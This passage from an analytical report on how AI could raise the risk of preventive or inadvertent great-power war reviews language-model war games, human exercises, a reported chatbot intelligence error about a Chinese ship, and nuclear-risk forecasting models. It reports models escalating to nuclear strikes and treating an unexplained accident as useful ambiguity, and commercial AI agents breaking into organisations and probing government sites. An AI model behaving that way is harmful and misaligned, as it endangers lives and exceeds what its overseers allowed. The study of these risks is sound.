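| Resource race | 15 turns | The side ahead at the deadline takes everything | Preventive |
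| Standoff | 12 turns | Each day of inaction strengthens your rival | Preventive |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Your rival is preparing to overthrow you | Depends on whether the report is true |
| First-strike fear | 15 turns | Your rival may launch nuclear missiles within hours | Inadvertent, because the warning is false |

The power-transition games should test preventive reasoning most directly. In every one of them, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted. Some of these arguments probably repeated the briefing. Claude explained one aggressive opening by writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". GPT-5.2, which had no deadline in these games, never went above 450 and lost all three that it played against other models. That fits Powell's distinction between a gradual shift in power, which two governments can bargain over, and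 a sudden one, but the evidence comes from one model in a handful of games.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the briefings. The first-strike briefing said that success required decisive nuclear action, and the regime-survival briefing said that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Players might have used nuclear weapons after reading this even without a time limit. Payne acknowledges the problem, but he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that time pressure was responsible. He also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those rounds would be a much better comparison, but he does not list that scenario among those used in the open-ended games. Running each scenario with and without a time limit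 would easily settle the matter.

### Why the models climbed so high

The models never chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even a symbolic gesture. Their most accommodating choice, made 45 times, was to pull all forces back to where they had started. Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may make concession harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

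The rules of the game could explain part of the escalation more simply. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Using nuclear weapons reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. A player who conceded would usually lose territory immediately. A real president would also have to consider the deaths and possible objections from voters, generals and allies.

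Panda and Reddie suggest that language models escalate in war games because of their training data. The models learn about nuclear strategy from published writing, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private meetings whose records are not in the training data. Panda and Reddie admit that this is informed guesswork about systems that nobody can fully explain. If they are right, the models should also escalate in games with quite different rules, which other researchers could test.

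Neither explanation is enough alone. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached an escalation level of 850 within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, neither side went above 125. The rules were identical, so escalation was not inevitable, and the three models' training data presumably overlap a good deal. The models differ so much that a single rate of escalation for "AI" has little meaning. Payne also expected newer versions to replace all three models soon.

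### Comparing models with people

Payne's study has no human players, so it cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been in the same game. People might also escalate if the rules reward it.

Two years earlier, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Payne's games last longer and let players build reputations, and his results suggest that a later generation of models still tends to escalate, at least in some settings.

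*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 107 national security experts and language models simulating teams of players responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

The simulated teams also became more or less aggressive depending on whether the researchers asked the model to write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players, and the models could not reproduce the influence of a player's background or personal preferences. Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts omits how much the results depended on the prompt.

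The comparison between models and human experts provides only indirect evidence about preventive war and inadvertent escalation. The experiment varied who made the decisions, so it can show whether a model is a good substitute for a group of experts. On this evidence it is a poor one, and forecasters should not use the rate at which models attack in a game to estimate the rate at which governments would.

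### Games with human players

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends studying AI and nuclear danger through experimental war games, in which the organisers change one condition and hold the others constant. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, had already run two such games in early 2023, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security.

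The players advised a fictional country called Green, whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The organisers assigned them at random to two groups with the same maps, forces and objectives. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's military AI, and the other was told that the extent of that AI was unknown. In the first round each player chose three responses from a list of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. Purple then fired cruise missiles at the ally, and in the last round it attacked Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites.

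CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the first round. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of response, and nobody relied on military options alone. CSIS concludes that the result contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The experiment is too small to support such a general conclusion. With about 15 players in each group, it would probably have missed all but very large effects. If 25 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other chose some military option, a study of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. It would usually miss a rise from 25 to 40 per cent, which would matter a great deal in a real crisis. The players in each group also talked to one another, so their choices were not independent.

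The two groups also differed in what they knew about Purple's AI rather than in how much AI Purple had. CSIS says the finding is about varying levels of AI capability, but a test of that would have told one group that Purple's forces were highly automated and the other that they were not.

The players' discussions are more useful than the statistics for understanding inadvertent escalation. Players in both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, and worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake these for preparations to attack. The group that did not know the extent of Purple's AI wanted more direct contact with Purple's government to clear up the uncertainty. CSIS replies that an algorithm trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. That is reassuring only if developers do not adjust for the rarity of war. Developers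 who want a system to catch surprise attacks might deliberately make it more sensitive, and, as Horowitz points out, there are no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on.

The exercise could not test whether any of this would lead to war. Purple followed a script that made it escalate in every round whatever the players did, so neither a mistaken alert nor a reassuring message could change its behavior.

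RAND's exercises on AGI are the closest human evidence on the path to preventive war. Predd and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the US government had to respond to an AGI. Their estimates of that time depended on what they took AGI to be. This resembles GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines, except that the participants set their own deadline by how they defined AGI.

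Those beliefs were not randomly assigned, however. People who already favour forceful policies may be quicker to believe that the first country to build AGI will win everything. If so, changing that belief would not change their advice. An experiment could randomly give half the teams an intelligence report that a rival's lead would last for decades and the other half a report that it would last six months. The theory of preventive war predicts that the first group would recommend sabotage or attack more often, and the opposite result would be strong evidence against the theory.

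### From escalating models to accidental war

According to Panda and Reddie, commentators have concluded from Payne's study that AI will necessarily create dangerous new routes to escalation if armed forces build it into their decisions. Panda and Reddie object that games between language models produce data about language models and provide little evidence about crises that people control. Their objection is right if Payne's results are used to predict human behaviour, but a defence ministry that consults a model during a crisis needs data about that model.

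The results concern the advice that models give. When a model picks a nuclear strike from a list, the escalation is deliberate in RAND's terms, rather than the result of a misread radar or sunlight mistaken for a missile. If a president follows that advice in order to stop a rival from growing stronger, the war is preventive. The danger this advice adds depends on how often leaders take it.

Suppose that leaders in a serious crisis would order an attack 2 per cent of the time on their own judgement. Suppose also that an AI adviser recommends attack in 40 per cent of crises, and that leaders who would otherwise have held back follow that recommendation one time in twenty. The chance of attack roughly doubles, to 4 per cent. If they follow it only one time in two hundred, the chance rises to about 2.2 per cent. Games between models measure how often a model recommends attack, but not how often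 leaders would follow the recommendation. That depends on how far people trust machine output, and on whether the adviser is hawkish, like Payne's Claude, or as restrained as GPT-5.2 was without a deadline.

If a government instead let software control its forces, and the software attacked when no leader wanted war, the war would count as inadvertent under the sorting rule, even if the software's written reasoning made the attack look deliberate. Payne's results would then be directly relevant to the inadvertent path, but he observes that nobody proposes letting language models make decisions about nuclear weapons.

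Payne built accidents into his games. Whenever a player chose an action of 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps higher, and only that player knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of games. That figure doesn't measure how often real systems fail, because Payne chose the odds. Players took about 13 nuclear-level actions per game, so if he had set the chance at 1 per cent, only about one game in eight would have had an accident.

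All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in the first-strike scenario. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned each into an all-out attack. An accident of the same size during border skirmishes would have led only to heavier skirmishing. Deliberate escalation can therefore make a later accident much more dangerous, even if it doesn't make the accident more likely.

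A player that had an accident could say so publicly, much as a state could use a hotline to explain one. But some of the models' private notes suggest that they saw a benefit in leaving an accident unexplained. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an advantage.

Before each move, the models predicted what their rival would do, so their misjudgements can be measured. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rival's move by 200 points or more 11 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for Gemini and 6 per cent for Claude. Gemini more often overestimated its rivals, and on average it expected them to be more aggressive than they were. An intelligence service that relied on GPT-5.2 might miss an attack, while one that relied on Gemini might expect attacks that were not coming. Both errors could lead to inadvertent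 escalation, but the models were predicting other language models, and a foreign government may be easier or harder to predict.

The first-strike scenario comes closest to a false alarm. Each side read that the other might launch within hours, although neither player had any such plan when the game began. Gemini ordered all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. In another, Claude began by pulling its forces back, on the grounds that its intelligence was only of moderate confidence and had significant gaps. There were too few games to estimate how often either response would occur.

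A more informative experiment would have people make the decisions. Organisers could give every crisis team the same false warning, provide half the teams with an AI adviser, and count how many teams in each group checked the warning before acting. A second set of teams, again with and without the adviser, could face a rival that was about to pull ahead in AI. Testing the two situations separately would show whether the adviser made inadvertent escalation more likely but preventive war less likely, or the reverse. Panda and Reddie favour a similar approach, in which language models help human players think through an adversary's response. The players would still know that nobody was going to die, and the organisers would still have to decide how often the warning was false.

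## Incidents with military AI in use

Real operations can show how people respond to a false report more directly than a war game can. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US officers nearly sent an armed team aboard a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

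### The Chinese ship

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and other accounts based on CNN's story give this sequence:

1. **Source data.** An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. **False inference.** The analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
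3. **Formatting.** The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report.
4. **Circulation.** The report went round the military looking like any other.
5. **Preparation.** Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Military aircraft took off and, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel got ready to board.
6. **Discovery.** Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called the boarding off.

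Automation bias may explain why the analyst believed the chatbot. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. But automation bias does not explain why the commanders believed the report, because they apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced its central claim. They trusted the report's familiar format. Training them to be sceptical of AI would have made no difference unless the claim had been labelled as AI-generated.

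Accounts differ on how the secret intercepts reached the chatbot. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst entered them. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account that follows CNN closely, reports that the chatbot drew on government databases. The difference matters because an analyst who supplied the intercepts could have compared them with the chatbot's answer, while one who left the chatbot to retrieve them may never have looked at them.

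The whole story depends on CNN's four sources. Many outlets repeated CNN's account without confirming it, and some made it more dramatic. The headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* referred to nuclear arms on board, whereas CNN had reported components for a weapons programme. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to rigorous verification. The official neither confirmed nor denied the story. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators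 seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that their letter relies on public reports and does not independently establish what happened.

### How close the episode came to war

If CNN's account is right, the error was serious, because both the analyst and the commanders who planned the operation accepted it before a check caught it. But boarding a ship is still several steps from war. Chinese forces would have had to resist or Beijing would have had to retaliate, and the fighting would then have had to spread. If, for illustration, a boarding had a 5 per cent chance of leading to shooting between American and Chinese forces, and such shooting had a 2 per cent chance of growing into war, the chance of war would have been 0.1 per cent even if nobody had checked the report. One source's remark that it "almost started a war" would be an exaggeration if the chances were this low, but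 nobody knows the true ones.

Boarding the ship would also have tested the claim that it carried weapons components. The team would have searched it and found none, whereas a missile strike might have destroyed the evidence. A search settled a similar claim in 1993, when American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a weeks-long standoff, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The dispute angered China but did not lead to fighting. In 2026 American forces were already at war in the region and had much less time to wait for an inspection.

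China's public reaction to the 2026 case was fairly mild, perhaps partly because the boarding never took place. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted analysts in the state-run Global Times who wanted China and the US to work together on AI safety.

The reason officials looked again matters most for forecasting. If the rules require a second review of the intelligence before any boarding, that safeguard will probably work next time, but if one officer happened to be curious, the outcome depended on luck, as it did when Petrov was on duty in 1983. TechRadar reports that no information is available on which checks the military applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

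Any war that grew out of the boarding would have been inadvertent under the sorting rule. The operation was preventive in the sense that it was meant to stop nuclear components from reaching their destination, but it was not meant to keep China from growing stronger.

### Why one case gives no error rate

To turn the case into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many AI-assisted reports could have led to the use of force. One serious error would be a rate of 0.1 per cent if there were 1,000 such reports that spring, and 0.001 per cent if there were 100,000. Even with an exact count, the rate would be very uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval around a single event runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to about five and a half times it.

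The available figures do not show how often the military uses AI to assess threats. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Those prompts may include routine requests, such as editing a budget memo, that could not lead the military to send a boarding team. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* also notes that it is unclear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil at all. The official who spoke to The Daily Beast said that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats on any given day, which would amount to tens of thousands in three months, but did not say how many of those assessments involved AI.

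The number of errors is uncertain too. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, so a count of one is probably too low. But this case became public because it was alarming, while cases in which a chatbot reads a manifest correctly go unreported.

Analysts would also have to compare the result with reports written without AI, since people can make the same sort of mistake unaided, as the Yinhe case shows. They should compare the number of reports as well as the share that are wrong. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce and share information faster. If AI halved the error rate but doubled the number of reports, just as many false ones would reach commanders.

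### AI in the war with Iran

The US military has confirmed, mostly in general terms, that it used AI in the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped personnel process vast amounts of information quickly while humans decided what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told a Senate committee in May that an AI intelligence tool had helped drones and crewed aircraft avoid Iranian threats since the first day of the war, according to Seck (2026) in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*.

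The Washington Post reported in March that the military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting and planning system, to generate and rank targets. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) also cites media reports that the military used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in operations against leaders in Iran and Venezuela.

Claims that AI caused a particular strike need separate evidence. The most important case is the American strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026. In a July letter to the Pentagon, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cited a reported toll of at least 175 people, including about 120 children. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation. According to Bloomberg's reconstruction, as summarised by The New Indian Express, the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but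 had recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

The reporting does not establish that AI chose the school. A planner working by hand from the same database might have made the same mistake. AI may have contributed mainly by speeding up the work, leaving less time to check a recent image of the site. There may also have been too few people to check. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Maven project, said he could barely find people for targeting jobs even in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

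Comparing the chatbot's answer with its sources might have exposed the mistake about the ship. The same check would not have caught the error at Minab, because the source was out of date and software that reproduced it perfectly would still have identified the school as a military target.

### Intrusions by commercial AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions on its own, such as writing code and running it on other computers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites, AP reported.

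If a stray American AI agent got into a Chinese defence network, investigators there would find American software running from an American company's servers. They would also know that eight companies, including OpenAI, had agreed by May 2026 to put their AI on classified US military networks (Fudan University, *Drawing the Line*, 2026). The US government would deny ordering the intrusion whether or not it had. If the investigators believed that state operations outnumbered intrusions by stray agents 20 to 1, and nothing about this intrusion pointed either way, they should put the chance of a state operation at about 95 per cent.

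Chinese officials are already suspicious of American military AI. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson said that China opposes using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Officials who expect the kind of sabotage that MAIM proposes might interpret an agent in a data centre as sabotage, and an agent in a missile-warning network as preparation to strike.

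If war followed, it would belong to the inadvertent path, not the mixed class, because no government had chosen sabotage. The company's logs might show that the agent had acted without orders, and American officials could share them through the US–China incident channel announced in September 2026, but Chinese officials would still have to believe the logs were genuine.

### Why deployment leaves little evidence on preventive attack

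A government could decide to attack a rival's AI programme even if all its own AI systems were working perfectly. The evidence for this path to war is in private discussions and forecasts of the rival's progress, which malfunction logs don't include. If the president in the opening example had decided against the missile strikes, there would have been no incident to report.

Deployed systems provide a little evidence about preventive attack. A chatbot that can mistake a ship's cargo for nuclear components could also mistake an ordinary data centre for one where a rival is about to finish building AGI, so the ship case shows how a false estimate might reach a leader. Software that finds targets quickly might persuade leaders that an attack would work. But neither example indicates how often leaders would want to launch a preventive attack.

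This imbalance would distort a single estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI-related great-power war at 1 per cent a year, split equally between preventive war and inadvertent escalation, but records only the total. After several years with few serious errors, the forecaster halves the estimate to 0.5 per cent. But the good record applies only to the inadvertent path, so that half should fall to 0.25 per cent while the preventive half stays at 0.5, for a total of 0.75 per cent. If a run of bad incidents led the forecaster to double the original estimate to 2 per cent, the evidence would support only 1.5. A rival's progress towards AGI might also triple the preventive risk without adding any entries to an incident database.

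Even for inadvertent escalation, the evidence comes mainly from the United States, as it does for Cold War false alarms. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examines the Chinese military's requests for proposals, which show what the armed forces want to buy but not how often it fails. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that China's military newspaper has warned about models that endorse their users' mistakes. Chinese analysts probably have some of the same problems as American ones, but they are much less likely to describe a near miss to a journalist.

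### What incident records would have to contain

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* (2026), covers vessels that had caused no reported harm. The OECD classes them as a hazard because their military use could contribute to escalation. Tracking such hazards is reasonable, but a count of all the entries would combine them with incidents in which something had gone wrong.

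To estimate how often military AI brings forces close to fighting, researchers would need to know:

- how many AI-assisted reports or warnings there were, how many comparable ones people produced without AI, and how many of each could have led to force against a nuclear power;
- every serious error, including those that an analyst caught before anyone else read the report;
- who noticed each error, what evidence exposed it and how many people had already accepted it;
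- how far forces moved, and what the other side could see of the movement;
- how tense relations were at the time.

The armed forces already investigate some accidents in this much detail. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a US Navy inquiry into how the Navy shot down one of its own fighter jets. Investigators found that after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order anyone to hold fire. A similar timeline for the Chinese ship would show how long the false report circulated and how much time was left when someone questioned it.

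Governments could publish the totals without revealing the contents of any report. Data on preventive war would be more sensitive, because governments would have to disclose when their leaders had considered attacking a rival's AI programme and decided against it.

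## Forecasts, probability models and the errors of a single number

Until governments publish such records, analysts who want a number have to work with less evidence. They can break a path to war into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask well-informed people for a probability. Researchers have done both for nuclear war, sometimes with separate figures for deliberate and mistaken attacks. They did not forecast wars over AI or estimate preventive attack alone, but their methods show what a model of preventive war and inadvertent escalation would need.

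### A model of false alarms

The most detailed calculation concerns the inadvertent path. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a mistaken warning. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to a disaster. Engineers use the same method to assess nuclear power plants. On the American side, a false alarm has to pass through three stages:

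1. One type of sensor, either satellites or radar, picks up a possible missile, and officers confer about it.
2. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, officers further up the chain of command assess the threat.
3. If they have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before the enemy's missiles could disrupt the response.

Between 1977 and 1983, the American system reached the first stage between 43 and 255 times a year, and the second stage either twice a year or not at all. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm in either country that had reached the third stage, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered a nuclear response to what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket.

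The model's rules are looser in a crisis, when a single signal that nobody can explain in time might go straight to the president. Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0 to 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, and assumed it would last 13 to 30 days. They then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a new value for every uncertain number from its range.

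The results averaged 2 per cent a year, with a median of 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of them lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average fell to 1 per cent. Crises therefore accounted for about half the risk. At these rates the two countries would spend an average of little more than half a day a year in crisis, so a day of crisis was several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

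That 1 per cent is surprisingly high if taken at face value. A crisis begins in about 2.7 per cent of years on average, so the model implies a better than one-in-three chance that a crisis ends in a mistaken launch. Much of this high estimate comes from missing data. For steps that have never gone wrong, Barrett and colleagues used the same approach as Laplace's rule. After one case in which leaders did not launch, that rule still puts the chance that they launch the next time at one in three. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs are probably too high and that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to give more weight to its ranges and trends than to its exact values.

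When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, both in the past and today, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms, because each harmless alarm on record is also evidence that officers recognise mistakes. This result does not apply directly to an AI system that halved false alarms from now on, because the evidence from past alarms would remain. The estimated risk should then fall by half, unless officers became more willing to believe the remaining alarms.

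The model has no term for a deliberate attack. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Barrett and Baum worked, cautioned against recommending measures that reduce the risk of inadvertent war without further analysis of their effect on intentional nuclear war.

### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

Five years later, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out a model that includes both kinds of attack. In words, their main equation is:

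yearly rate of nuclear war = (rate of serious threats × chance that a threat leads to an intentional first strike) + (rate of false beliefs that a nuclear attack is under way × chance that such a belief leads to a strike)

The first half covers six scenarios and the second covers eight, which range from a misread military exercise to a terrorist bomb that a government blames on another state. Baum and colleagues also list 60 historical incidents that may have threatened to become nuclear war. They do not estimate any probabilities, because doing so would require considerable guesswork and the estimates would probably be quite wrong.

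The six scenarios in the first half combine three starting points (a direct war, a proxy war and a crisis without fighting) with two kinds of escalation, intentional and inadvertent, so the two halves do not correspond to the preventive and inadvertent paths. In three of the scenarios nobody wanted the conflict to widen, and these include the attacks on Soviet submarines that worried Posen. The other three cover every deliberate first use of nuclear weapons. A preventive nuclear strike on an AI programme would be one of many such cases, and a strike with conventional missiles would not appear at all.

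Baum and colleagues also describe an earlier model, by Hellman (2008), whose result depends heavily on steps with no historical record. Hellman estimated from past events that incidents which could start a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis occur at a rate of 6 per cent a year, and that a third of them do start one. He could only guess how often such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and how often that would lead to full-scale war, so he used a range of 10 to 50 per cent for each. The resulting probability of full-scale war is between about 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year, a 25-fold range that comes from those two guesses.

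### What forecasters agree and disagree about

The largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

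Williams and colleagues also asked for the chance of three kinds of nuclear detonation by 2030, excluding tests. They took the definitions from Barrett's earlier work. The figures in brackets show the range of the middle half of the answers.

| Kind of detonation | Definition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Leaders decide to attack on accurate information | 1.0% (0.1–10%) | 0.5% (0.1–2%) |
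| Inadvertent | Leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and launch | 1.3% (0.1–10%) | 0.1% (0.01–0.5%) |
| Accidental | Safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without orders from leaders | 1.0% (0.01–10%) | 0.05% (0.01–0.3%) |

The two groups come closest to agreeing about deliberate attack, for which the median expert's figure is twice the median superforecaster's. It is 13 times as high for inadvertent attack and 20 times as high for accidents. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how often errors lead to nuclear use, which the headline figures of 5 and 1 per cent don't show. A government that trusted the experts would worry about mistaken attacks at least as much as deliberate ones, rather than concentrate on deterring deliberate attack as the superforecasters' figures would suggest. Neither group has a record of predicting nuclear attacks, because there have been none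 since 1945.

Other professional forecasters, in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, ranked the dangers differently. They put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, and thought an accident or a response to a false alarm was the most likely route to nuclear escalation. They were considering one conflict in one year, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Together, the results give little reason to assume a fixed ratio between the paths.

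Knowing that a deliberate detonation would happen by 2030 would quadruple the median expert's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Knowing that an inadvertent one would happen would triple the estimate, and an accidental one would leave it unchanged. Some participants thought that an accident would reduce the danger by frightening governments into action. Williams and colleagues warn that these answers do not measure cause and effect, because a detonation may simply reveal that relations were already bad.

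None of the three definitions fits preventive war well. A country could launch a deliberate attack as a last resort in a losing war, without fearing a rising rival. The definition of a deliberate attack also requires accurate information, so a nuclear strike by a president who wrongly believed that a rival was months from AGI would not fit any of the three.

The survey's closest figure for conventional war is the chance of a conflict between China and the United States that causes 500 deaths before 2030. The median expert put it at 10 per cent and the median superforecaster at 6 per cent, or roughly 2 and 1 per cent a year. Those figures cover conflict from any cause. The median expert also gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan in the same period, so much of the risk may be unrelated to AI.

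A total can badly mislead someone who does not know which risks it combines. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and the median answer was 20 per cent. According to Barrett and colleagues, 79 per cent of the respondents thought the attackers would be terrorists. If the risk divided in the same proportion, an attack by a government would account for only about 4 of the 20 percentage points.

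Most published judgements about preventive attack on an AI programme are expressed in words rather than numbers. Burdette and Demelash, for example, conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. Words are even easier to misread than totals. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at the Bay of Pigs at 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy that it was "a fair chance". He reportedly thought the odds were favourable. A reader could likewise take "low" to mean 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent.

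### A ten-year example

A hypothetical example can show what goes wrong when one figure represents both paths to war. Suppose that, without AI, the annual hazard is 0.1 per cent for preventive war and 0.4 per cent for inadvertent war. Suppose also that AI raises the preventive hazard to 0.5 per cent for three years, while a rival is close to a breakthrough, and the inadvertent hazard to 0.6 per cent for the whole decade.

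Let H stand for the sum of the yearly hazards for both paths over ten years. The chance of at least one war in that time is 1 − e^(−H), a formula that Baum and colleagues also use. Without AI, H is 10 × 0.5 per cent, or 0.05, and the risk is 4.9 per cent. With AI, H is 0.082 and the risk is 7.9 per cent.

| Case | Preventive hazard, ten-year sum | Inadvertent hazard, ten-year sum | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
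| Without AI | 1.0% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| With AI | 2.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| Fivefold rise applied to the pooled hazard for three years | 11.0% for both together | | 10.4% |
| With AI, preventive hazard halved | 1.1% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| With AI, inadvertent hazard halved | 2.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| With AI, pooled hazard halved | 4.1% for both together | | 4.0% |

Suppose a forecaster has only the pooled hazard of 0.5 per cent and learns that a rival's progress makes a preventive attack five times as likely. The forecaster might multiply the whole hazard by five for three years and get 10.4 per cent. That estimate is too high, even though it leaves out AI's effect on inadvertent war, because it also multiplies the risk of war from false alarms by five. Evidence about a rival's data centres is no reason to raise that risk.

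A different mistake gives a total much closer to the 7.9 per cent from the separate hazards. If the forecaster notices only that AI has made errors 50 per cent more dangerous, and raises the pooled hazard by half for the whole decade, the risk comes to 7.2 per cent. But this spreads the danger evenly at 0.75 per cent a year, whereas the separate hazards add up to 1.1 per cent in each of the three dangerous years and 0.7 per cent in the others. A government that relied on the pooled figure would not know when to be most careful.

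Pooling the two risks causes more trouble when a government is choosing what to do. Williams and colleagues asked participants how six policies together would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert thought they would halve it. In the example, a measure that halves the pooled hazard reduces the risk from 7.9 to 4.0 per cent. But if the measure halves only the hazard of inadvertent war, the risk falls to 5.1 per cent, and if it halves only the hazard of preventive war, the risk falls to 6.9 per cent. Even eliminating preventive war would leave a risk of 5.8 per cent.

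With separate figures, a government can also work out how large a side effect it could accept. A measure that halves the preventive hazard does no good overall if it raises the inadvertent hazard by more than about 18 per cent. A measure that halves the inadvertent hazard is worthwhile unless it raises the preventive hazard to more than 2.4 times its original level. These limits depend entirely on the invented numbers. If the numbers instead reflected superforecasters' views of the two kinds of attack, halving the inadvertent hazard would probably bring much less benefit.

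The benefit of a promise not to attack AI programmes also depends on when it applies. If the promise halved the preventive hazard only in the three dangerous years, it would bring more than two-thirds of the benefit of halving it for the whole decade. A promise that covered only the other seven years would bring less than half as much benefit as the three-year one.

### Wars that both estimates include

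Suppose that one team puts the chance of preventive war over a decade at 10 per cent, and another team does the same for inadvertent war. The chance of either could be 10, 19 or 20 per cent:

- It is 20 per cent if the two teams are forecasting different first wars. A decade can have only one first war, so the two chances add up.
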